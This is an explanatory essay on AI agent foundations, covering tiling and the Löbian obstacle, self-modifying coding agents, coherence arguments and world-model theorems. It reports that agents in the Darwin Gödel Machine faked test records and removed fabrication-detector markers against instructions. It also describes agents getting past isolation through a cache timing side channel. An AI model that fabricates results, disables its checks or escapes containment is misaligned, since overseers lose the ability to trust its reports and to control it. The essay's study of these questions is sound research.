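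They did not find this theorem very satisfying. An agent that has settled everything in advance has no later decisions left to trust, and a real agent has to work some things out later. So they turned to a version of the theory that chooses one action at a time, but this version has a new problem. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button, forget having done so, and then press again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent is 80% sure it will press red the other time, it expects 0.2 × $10 = $2 from green and 0.8 × $5 = $4 from red. It therefore presses red, although it would be better off modifying itself to always press green.

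Demski and colleagues could prove that agents of this kind tile by assuming that the agents never fall into such traps, but they attributed the resulting self-trust to a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then looked for narrower assumptions, such as that each self-modification changes only one decision and is worth exactly as much as the agent making that decision unaided. They wrote that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they offer significant practical advice.

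The work has since moved towards more realistic agents. In *Understanding Trust*, self-modifications were a special class of actions that always worked. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, allows that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, according to *understanding trust project update* (2026). *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to drop the assumption that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and to require only that its errors shrink on average as it learns. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, by 2026 Demski had given lower priority to perfecting decision theory and was instead modelling human intellectual progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asking when the human one should trust the AI one.

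"I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling", reads a comment under *seeking collaborators*, apparently by Demski. The reason given is that theorems about probabilistic agents seem strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions. So the researcher most active in the field no longer treats the Löbian obstacle as its central problem, but still thinks that self-trust needs a theory. Few others have worked on one. In 2013 a computer-systems researcher suggested waiting a decade or two before judging whether MIRI's work had caught on. In late 2024 Demski knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on it.

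### Whether real reasoners have the problem

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, argued in 2013 that the obstacle wouldn't matter in practice. People predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without having solved it, and he had seen no argument that AI should be different.

The other example came from program analysis. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can answer any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Yet engineers routinely prove that particular programs behave as they should, partly because they can choose to write programs that are easy to reason about. Steinhardt thought a self-modifying AI could do the same. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions and work out which regions each new decision procedure might lead to. Checking the resulting finite map is a solvable problem. The AI would have to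 reject some safe changes because they were hard to check, but Steinhardt didn't think this was much of a loss.

A researcher working on the obstacle, apparently Fallenstein, replied that it has nothing to do with undecidability, because the agent doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. In the derivation above, it fails to approve a copy of itself, whose code it can read in full. Steinhardt had also suggested that every proposed change should come with a proof of its safety. Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work had started from this design. A person can reason that such an AI will accept only changes with safety proofs, and so only safe changes, but the AI can't reason this way about itself. In a long line of AIs it would need to, because the first can't understand the design of the millionth. It has to rely on a general argument that each safe AI builds only safe AIs.

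Another participant gave the example of a robot that bakes cakes in a box, where there is also a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The robot proposes to replace a slow sorting routine in its own code with a faster one. The participant suggested that the module could approve this change, and it could, because checking that two routines produce the same sorted list takes no theory of self-trust. Steinhardt's methods suit changes like this very well. A theory of self-trust might be needed if the robot proposed to replace the safety module with a cleverer one, and the old module couldn't follow the new one's reasons for allowing a plan.

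Evolution produced people, who plan for their future selves, without any theory of self-trust. This is strong evidence that a capable reasoner can exist before anyone has solved the problem of self-trust, but weaker evidence that it could rewrite itself many times and keep its goals, because people have never done that. One commenter noted that people are often wrong even about how they will feel in another mood. Natural selection also produced people who use contraception, although it favoured reproduction.

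Fallenstein accepted that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but asked whether it would be reliable enough for self-modification. Fallenstein's example was a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself, while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either end up broken or with very different values, or realise how much confidence each change required and give up on most of them. Steinhardt didn't think this example described their disagreement well, but accepted Fallenstein's next description as essentially right. On that description, Steinhardt thought there was probably some form of reasoning that escapes Löb's theorem, as human reasoning does, and is still safe enough for an AI that modifies itself. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely.

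Even a tiny risk per change adds up when an agent changes itself many times. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals have about a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand changes, about a 37% chance of surviving a million, and practically no chance of surviving a billion. This was Yudkowsky's reason in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* for wanting something like proof. If the axioms are true, a billion proofs from them add no further risk. But the axioms have to describe the machine and its goal correctly, and a false one can undermine every proof at once. Yudkowsky had in mind changes made inside a computer chip, where the description is most likely to be accurate. Proving that the agent's goal will stay the same also doesn't prove that the goal was good.

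Christiano replied to Steinhardt that people evidently can think "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", yet no formal framework captured that kind of reasoning. He took people's ability to reason this way as a reason to expect that there was something to discover, regardless of how many changes an AI would make. This is a good reason for scientific curiosity, but it doesn't show that AI developers need the discovery.

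Steinhardt also wanted a concrete example of an AI that would encounter the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, explaining that nobody could write down a general AI of any kind, let alone one that rewrites itself. That justification is weaker now that researchers have built AI agents that rewrite parts of themselves.

### From proofs to tests

Before MIRI worked on programs that improve themselves by proof, Jürgen Schmidhuber described one in 2003, called the Gödel machine. While it works on its tasks, it searches for a proof that some rewrite of its own code would raise its expected utility. When it finds one, it makes the change. It can rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. If the new version will also rewrite itself based on proofs in the same system, a general argument that those later rewrites will be good runs into the Löbian obstacle.

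In practice the Gödel machine failed for a more basic reason. For most useful changes to an AI, nobody can prove that the change is beneficial, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Giving a coding agent a new testing tool might help it or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained and what tasks it faces. So their system makes the change and measures the result.

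The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, some instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model's weights never change. The agent can alter only the code around the model. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
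2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent then receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming problems, and on more if it does well. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

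Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested whether the best agents kept their advantage when given a different language model or moved to the other benchmark.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
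| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, for the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

A human engineer might have made the same improvements. For example, the agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to try a problem several times and choose the best answer. Two control experiments support the claim that self-modification itself helped. When the original agent made all the changes to later agents, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, a bad change made later improvements harder. Two changes in the best SWE-bench agent's lineage lowered the score at first. A Gödel machine would have made those changes only if it could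 prove that they would improve later results.

The results are limited, since the starting agent was deliberately basic and the best SWE-bench agent, after two weeks of computing, only matched the best open-source agent designed by people. But the system did improve its own ability to write code, which it also uses to modify itself. Nobody had given it a solution to the Löbian obstacle, and it doesn't contain one. It never has to conclude that its successor's reasoning is sound, because an outside test decides which successors are kept. At least for self-improvement on this scale, neither the builders nor the system needed the theory.

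Later systems have extended this approach. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. This makes it less dependent on the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that an agent with a good score will also be good at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can edit its own procedure for making modifications, and that it improved in several domains.

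### What tests leave out

None of this shows that goals stay the same from one version to the next. Goals had little chance to drift in the Darwin Gödel Machine because the model was frozen, the researchers set the benchmark, and the agents ran under strict time limits inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. People monitored the changes, and the archive recorded where each one came from. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they warned that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, self-modification could amplify the resulting faults over generations.

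One of their side experiments shows how this can begin. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers worked, reported that some agents had faked records of tests they never ran. The researchers then set the system the task of reducing such fabrications. In some cases the agents removed the markers that the scoring code used to detect a fabrication, although the researchers had told them not to. This raised the score and stopped the detector from working. The researchers caught it because they could read the record of changes.

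Tests are also much better at finding common faults than rare ones. An agent that has lost the ability to edit code fails at once, and the system discards it. But if an agent passes 200 independent tests of some safety property, one can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1.5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a change has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure would take about three million tests for each change. Even then, the result would hold only if the tests resembled the situations in which the agent will later act, and if the agent behaved the same way when nobody was testing it.

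Proof was supposed to make up for this weakness, but the existing tiling theorems don't cover agents built around large language models, whose goals nobody can write down exactly. If developers keep the model, the benchmark and the selection procedure out of the agent's reach, those fixed parts can check its changes, and it doesn't need to trust itself. Hyperagents already lets the agent change part of the modification procedure. Zhang and colleagues name rewriting the training script, and so the model itself, as a future direction. The more of these parts an agent can alter, the more its later behaviour depends on whether it has a reason to leave its safeguards in place.

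## What theorems say any capable agent must have

The Darwin Gödel Machine didn't need a way round the Löbian obstacle, but other theorems are about properties that capable agents supposedly do need. A necessity result, as the term is used here, is a theorem proving that any agent that reaches a stated level of performance must have a stated property. Such a result would apply even to AI that people build by trial and error, without knowing the theorem. The best-known argument for such a property is about consistent preferences, and it proves less than people often think.

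### Preferences that go in circles

*Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes someone who prefers a cup with one lump of sugar to one with two lumps, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one. Suppose an agent with these preferences will pay 10 cents to swap its cup for one it likes better. It starts with one lump and $30. A trader offers it three lumps, then two, then one, each for 10 cents. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with one lump again and $29.70. After 100 rounds it has no money left.

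An agent that ranked the cups in a fixed order would stop paying once it had its favourite. Any fixed order would work, as Yudkowsky notes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. There are six ways to rank three pizza toppings, and an agent with any of those rankings would never pay to trade its way back to the topping it started with.

The trading example doesn't show that advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility, though some writers on AI have concluded this because a competent system wouldn't waste its money. An agent that never meets the trader loses nothing, and the trader can't profit without knowing the agent's preferences and having the cups to sell. An agent that remembers the last round can also refuse the next one.

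Avoiding cycles doesn't make an agent an expected-utility maximiser either. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they meet four conditions. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, gave the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you prefer neither and the dollar doesn't change that, your preferences are incomplete.

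You could then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and the album for the egg alone, and be a dollar worse off. But your preferences don't force you to make both swaps. You can avoid such losses by never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. If you know in advance which trades are coming, and your strict preferences are transitive, this rule never makes you act against a preference. EJT concluded that the AI safety literature's "coherence theorems" don't exist, because none of the theorems it cites proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a pointless loss. The sugar example does support Yudkowsky's looser claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that ruling out a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour corresponds to imposing a particular kind of consistency.

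Even if advanced AI did maximise expected utility, we could infer very little from that alone, because many kinds of behaviour fit the description. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that even an "agent" that does nothing fits it. The agent with the sugar could be a maximiser too, if it values having three lumps at noon, two a minute later and one a minute after that.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the weaker claim that these arguments give a reason to expect pressure towards coherence. Recent evidence fits this fairly well. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares 20 language models and finds fewer cycles in the preferences of the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67. Some weaker models tend to pick the option in a certain position, which can produce cycles. Among the 14 models without a strong bias of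 this kind, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. But the models broke another standard rule of rational choice, that adding a third option shouldn't change how someone chooses between the first two.

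The remaining cycles may come from a mixture of several consistent rankings rather than a single muddled set of preferences, which is how *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains them. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest of the time. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of two thirds. A trader could still make money from this model, though more slowly than from the agent with the sugar. So consistency seems to increase with capability, but no theorem shows that a capable agent must be consistent.

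### How to recover a model of the world from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that general agents must contain world models. Their proof starts from the agent's performance and assumes nothing about its rationality. They consider an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with some fixed probability. The agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities, such as "pushing this door opens it 30% of the time".

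Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 10%, this robot has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

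Suppose a researcher wants to find out how often a push opens the door, but can only give the robot goals and watch what it does. The door closes again after each push, so the robot can try any number of times.

1. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then get the door to open at most *r* times in 10 pushes, or turn right and then get it to open more than *r* times.
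2. The researcher repeats this for each value of *r* from 0 to 10, and notes only which way the robot turns.
3. For *r* = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a perfect robot turns right. For *r* = 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it turns left.
4. A perfect robot would switch at this point only if the door's probability of opening were between about 26% and 35%. With 100 pushes instead of 10, it would switch at *r* = 30, which narrows the range to between about 29.6% and 30.6%.

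Doing this for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment. The robot never has to state a probability, and the researcher never has to look inside it. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues proved that

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, where P is 30%, this gives the following maximum errors in percentage points:

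| Maximum depth of goals | δ = 10% | δ = 50% | δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 20.5 |
| 1,001 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 10,001 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Even an agent that performs only a tenth as well as possible must have an accurate model if it can maintain that performance on very long tasks. But the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With a depth of 101 and a δ of 10%, the error for an event with a probability of 0.1% can be almost five times the probability itself. The agent could therefore know nothing about rare accidents, which may be exactly what a safety inspector wants to ask about.

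The result also depends on goals that take several steps. A robot that only has to choose the best next action may know that pushing a door works better than pulling it without knowing how well either works. Richens and colleagues proved that we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. An agent with a single long-term goal needs some knowledge of the world, but perhaps not much. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for a single reward contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full model would contain up to 1,900 separate probabilities.

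An earlier theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is often summed up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is weaker than that summary, as Richens and colleagues point out, because its "model" can be any fixed rule for choosing actions, even one that always picks the same action.

### Knowing what causes what

The forerunner of the 2025 theorem was about changes to the environment instead of changes of goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it can keep making good decisions after any of a large set of changes to its environment. The model is exact if the agent's decisions are perfect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature only as long as the machinery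 around it stays the same. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, a device that still succeeded would need some way to keep track of what causes what.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. If the treatment lowers fever, the doctor has to know that infection causes fever and not the other way round, or they will mistake a normal temperature for a sign that the patient has no infection. In a ward that never changed, knowing that infection and fever occur together might be enough. This is why Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

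The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and that its decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment. The proof also excludes a few very finely balanced cases.

### Agents that are good at some things and bad at others

A real AI system may excel at one task and fail at another that looks no harder. The 2025 theorem requires some minimum performance on every goal, so a single complete failure makes δ equal to 1, and the error bound becomes uninformative.

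Richens and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random actions in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, however long it trained. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from the agents' choices. The model's average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agent still did well on average, and the bound shrinks the same way for agents that meet the assumption. The environment was tiny, though, and they trained only one kind of agent.

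Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, then proved a version for average performance, which also covers agents that choose partly at random and, with some changes, agents that can't see everything. One consequence is that such agents need memory. Suppose a delivery robot is standing in one of two identical-looking corridors. A left turn leads to the lift 90% of the time in the first corridor and 10% of the time in the second, and the robot can tell them apart only by remembering how it got there. A robot with no such memory has to bet the same way in both corridors on whether a left turn will lead to the lift, so it wins half its bets on average, while a robot that remembers wins 90%. A robot that comes close to 90% must therefore have some record of the difference, whether or not its designers built one in.

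Nayebi proved that if two agents do nearly perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than it needs for them, both must keep the same distinctions in memory. This might eventually help researchers apply what they learn about the inside of one AI system to another. But these conclusions hold only for the tasks in the test. If the robot never has to find the lift, we can't conclude anything about whether it can tell the corridors apart.

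In some cases, the mathematics also seems to prove too much. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that act at random, provided δ is below ½, and to agents that see only part of their environment. The extended theorem applies even to an agent that sees nothing. For goals like the one with the door, a blind agent can choose its bet and then wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It has to know the probability to bet well, but it never has to find out whether it has won. Cifuentes notes that the blind agent would not need to know the probability if its goals were about what it observes, and that the theorem might be false if slow success counted for less.

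### Agents that predict themselves

In all these theorems, the environment behaves according to fixed probabilities. This is no longer true if the environment contains other agents that learn and make predictions, including about the first agent. If Ann tries to predict Ben by simulating him, and Ben predicts Ann the same way, neither simulation ever finishes. No program can always predict other programs, because someone could write a program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite.

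*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with a hypothetical oracle that programs can ask whether a given program has more than some probability of outputting 1. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below that threshold, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose the contrary program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 50%, and does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite "yes" would make it output 0, and a definite "no" would make it output 1, so both would be wrong. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly 50%, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The paper proves that an oracle exists that can answer all such questions consistently, including questions about programs that consult it.

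This solves a problem for agents that learn by updating probabilities. Suppose the agent starts by giving the true description of its world a probability of one in a million, and every rival description makes each new observation half as likely as the true one does. After 20 observations the agent gives the true description about even odds, and after 40 it is practically certain of it. If it had started at zero, no amount of evidence could have raised the probability. Theorists call a non-zero starting probability for the truth a "grain of truth". AIXI starts at zero for any world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and such a world isn't one.

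*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) replaces computable environments with those that a program could compute with the help of a reflective oracle. Such a program could also compute an ideal agent that considers all of these environments, so the agent can consider the possibility of meeting another agent as capable as itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this to games whose rules the players may not know. "Limit-computable" describes strategies that a computer can approach through a series of guesses that eventually stop changing, though the computer can't tell when they have. The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

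The most ambitious of these projects comes from Google. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict what they will do as well as what they will see. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, and they give simpler universes more weight. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so such an agent starts out expecting some resemblance between itself and others. It then treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues used reflective oracles to prove that these agents can predict one another consistently. Theoretical work on this continues, for example in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026).

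These results prove that an agent can fully include itself in its predictions without contradiction, but not that every capable agent has to. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent must consider what others believe about it to predict them accurately. That is plausible, but their theorems are about agents that already have the design they describe. Those agents are also far beyond what any real computer could run, so we can't conclude from the theorems whether the next commercial AI will have a model of itself.

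### Embodying a theorem without knowing it

If the assumptions of the world-model theorems hold, a general agent will contain a world model whether or not its developer has heard of them. Someone who knows only how well the agent performs can therefore use the theorems to infer something about what it has learned, even if nobody designed it to learn that. This counts against premise 4 of the dilemma.

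In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a neural network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. As Richens and Everitt recount, the network developed a representation of the board that nobody had put there. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. They published this in 2022, before either of the world-model theorems, so it can't count as a successful prediction from them. A representation of the current board is also less than a model of what each move would lead to. But a necessity result could lead people to expect this kind of feature before anyone looks for it.

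Some uses of the theorem don't require anyone to examine the agent's internals. If a company promises an agent that can handle long and varied tasks without having learned how its environment works, the theorem gives customers a reason to doubt that promise. If nobody can learn the dynamics of some part of the economy well enough to predict it, no training method will produce an agent that reliably achieves long-term goals there. Richens and colleagues also hope that people could extract the world models of capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. However, their method extracts one probability at a time, and the real world has far too many states to list.

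The assumptions are a more serious problem. In the theorem, the robot can always go back and push the door again. In the real world, some actions are irreversible, tasks have deadlines, and the rules change. The proof also uses goals that customers don't set, such as having a door open at most 37 times in 100 pushes, and nobody has shown that a commercial AI system does well on the whole set of goals it needs. But the proof needs far fewer goals than the theorem mentions, and Cifuentes found a version that uses only goals with two alternatives. Nayebi's average-case theorems, and the experiment in which agents failed at some goals, also suggest that the result doesn't fail entirely as soon as an assumption does. For real systems, it's probably best to treat the theorem as a reason to expect a world model in the areas where a system has done well on long and varied tasks, and then to test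 for one.

The theorem establishes that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not where in the network that information is or whether the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. This makes it of little use to a developer deciding how to build a system. It's more useful to someone judging a finished system, but even they would learn nothing from it about the system's aims. An accurate model of how people react to bad news, for example, would be equally useful for comforting them and for manipulating them.

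## Would AI developers find the needed results anyway?

The world-model theorems came from Google DeepMind, an AI developer. This seems to support premise 2 of the dilemma, that developers will find any result they need whether or not anyone looks for it early. But Richens and colleagues published their theorem in 2025, when companies were already selling AI agents. The premise is reassuring only if developers find a result before they release a system that depends on it. How likely that is depends on what they need the result for.

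### What developers have a reason to look for

Suppose every agent a company builds loses track of its task after an hour, and nobody can fix this without a new theory of planning. The company sees the failure in every test and has little to sell until it finds the theory, and its competitors are looking for the theory too. Premise 2 is close to a tautology when a system can't work at all without a result, because there is no working system until someone has the result.

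A system that lacks a result it needs for safety may still pass its tests and make money. When agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled the detector for fabricated tests, their score went up, so disabling it looked like progress. Even a company that suspects a danger may have too little reason to wait. Suppose launching a year early would earn a $300 billion company an extra $10 billion, but carries a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $2 trillion. The company can't lose more than its $300 billion, so its own expected loss is $3 billion. Launching early is therefore profitable for the company, even though the expected loss to the world is $20 billion.

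Commercial support is weakest for results whose only use is to predict what a system will do. A theorem about how some kind of agent will behave in a few years helps rivals, regulators and the public as much as the company that paid for it. Companies can also sell a system without the theorem, since customers mostly buy one for what it does now.

However, customers and regulators value reliability as well as capability, and some companies do spend money on safety and understanding. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how OpenAI had its own agents attack the barriers meant to keep them apart. Agents on separate virtual machines had to exchange secrets without a network connection or a shared file. They did so through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. One agent pushed selected data out of the cache, and the other read the message by timing how long the data took to reload.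 Clark also reports that Resolution, an AI safety start-up, spent about $135,000 in a week having AI agents write a machine-checkable proof of a geometry theorem. Resolution hopes to use the theorem to study how training shapes what a model learns. This is research into predicting behaviour, though the same knowledge might also help people train more capable models.

But customers can only pay for reliability they can recognise. If a bank's agent sends one payment in a hundred to the wrong account, and the bank makes 10,000 payments a day, it will see about 100 errors on the first day. An agent that makes one error in ten million payments would take nearly three years, on average, to make its first. Until then the bank can't easily tell it from a perfect one. A regulator could demand that companies rule out such rare failures, but only if somebody knows how to check for them, which may be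 what the missing result would have shown how to do.

Many mathematicians doubt that AI companies' incentives serve understanding even in mathematics. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists. The headline of the French version described a deep divergence between the companies' goals and those of mathematicians. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post about senior mathematicians leaving for AI companies, thought that mathematics had so far mainly made AI more capable, with almost no regard for whether people could control it. These are opinions, but they fit what one would expect from the companies' incentives.

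### How long good ideas go unnoticed

Anyone deciding whether to work on a problem can ask what would happen if they didn't. If someone else would find the same result two years later, working on it gains the world only two extra years with the result. This is the replaceability argument, and premises 2 and 3 are an extreme version of it in which those two years are worth nothing. The usual length of this gap depends on how quickly researchers pick up the ideas within their reach.

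In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI argued in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that theoretical discoveries are often made decades after they become possible. In an efficient financial market, bargains are quickly bought up, but Muehlhauser thought theory was much less efficient. Philosophers in Jeremy Bentham's time, around 1800, had the tools to discuss how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, but philosophers didn't seriously do so until 1989. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1959 how machines that design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", and no professional philosopher analysed the idea until 2010. The 2013 result on how much a probabilistic reasoner can know about its own beliefs used ideas from at least as far back as the 1940s.

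Muehlhauser expected progress to be easiest on problems that offer no quick profit, have had little attention from good researchers, have recently come within reach of new tools, or matter only to people with unusual views. Young researchers in particular have to choose work that will get them tenure quickly. If this is right, a small group that cares about a neglected question could find important results long before anyone else.

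Muehlhauser also pointed out that decision theory didn't fit, since it has had plenty of attention and a philosopher can make a name in it, yet a MIRI workshop had just turned up many easy results there. Commenters objected to the other examples too, arguing that the path from an old idea to a new one looks short in hindsight, but the people searching for it had a vast number of other paths to try. One commenter added that some of the examples had only become relevant when people started to worry about advanced AI, and that researchers had then taken them up fairly soon. That would support premise 2, since it suggests that people find ideas quickly once they want them.

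Steinhardt, who also doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered in practice, thought that research was about as efficient as much of industry. Somebody else had already thought of almost every promising idea Steinhardt had, including some that had seemed quite clever. The exceptions needed an unusual combination of skills. For example, one paper on checking the behaviour of systems subject to chance required three techniques, and few people in robotics knew all three. Someone else had published a similar paper but apparently lacked the third technique, and so hadn't put the problem in a form that worked for systems of practical size. Steinhardt estimated that researchers use up most of the easy applications of a tool new to machine learning within five years.

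On this view, MIRI's easy results were poor evidence of inefficiency. Some were about agents that choose by proving things about one another's programs, a version of decision theory that MIRI had invented and nobody else used. Steinhardt compared this to a high-school pastime of inventing new mathematical objects and studying their properties. It is easy to be the first to prove a theorem about something you have just invented. Christiano agreed that these agents were a toy problem where people should expect fast progress. Christiano also thought there were many plausibly important theoretical questions for each person able to work on them, so a capable group shouldn't be surprised to make progress.

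Both sides may well be right about the fields they had in mind. Steinhardt's evidence comes mostly from machine learning, where many people want the next result, while Muehlhauser's comes from questions that hardly anyone had a professional reason to answer. Even in pure mathematics, a proof can go unwritten for lack of a reward. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. Bessis had already left academia to found a start-up, and never wrote out the proof. Nobody else had much to gain from writing it up, since Bessis had claimed the result.

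So the results developers are least likely to look for are probably also the ones other researchers would take longest to find. Five years is quick for science, but AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

Christiano's point about pace matters here. Suppose developers will release a system in 2032 whose safety depends on a result, R, and that without dedicated work somebody will find R in 2034. Research that brings R forward by three years gives developers a year to use it before release. But if the same research also helps them build the system three years sooner, they release it in 2029 and R still comes two years too late. To help, the research has to speed up understanding more than it speeds up building, and a theorem useful for both may not do that.

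### Theorems for a few hundred dollars

Estimates of when people would otherwise find a result must now account for AI that does mathematics. In March 2026 a theorist in agent foundations, apparently John Wentworth, reported that language models worked best as an improved search engine. The theorist said they could recall relevant facts, write useful code and occasionally complete a technical proof by combining known facts, but were "almost always useless" for anything novel.

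By June the evidence was already more mixed. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions and had expert referees judge the answers. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that passed. On one problem, a system found an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. The systems did best when a problem resembled one in the literature, and they tended to write out routine steps carefully while skipping the hardest ones.

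In early October, OpenAI published a model's results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had been given. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. Many results in computer science had assumed it was true. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035, according to Yudkowsky, who is quoted in *Claude and Levent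 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026).

AI may now be useful for novel mathematics. If R is a precise conjecture in agent foundations, developers who need it can probably have a model try to prove it within days. That makes premise 2 more plausible than it was in 2013. It also weakens Muehlhauser's case for dedicated researchers, since cheap AI can work on questions that researchers have no career incentive to study. But someone has to state R before a model can try to prove it.

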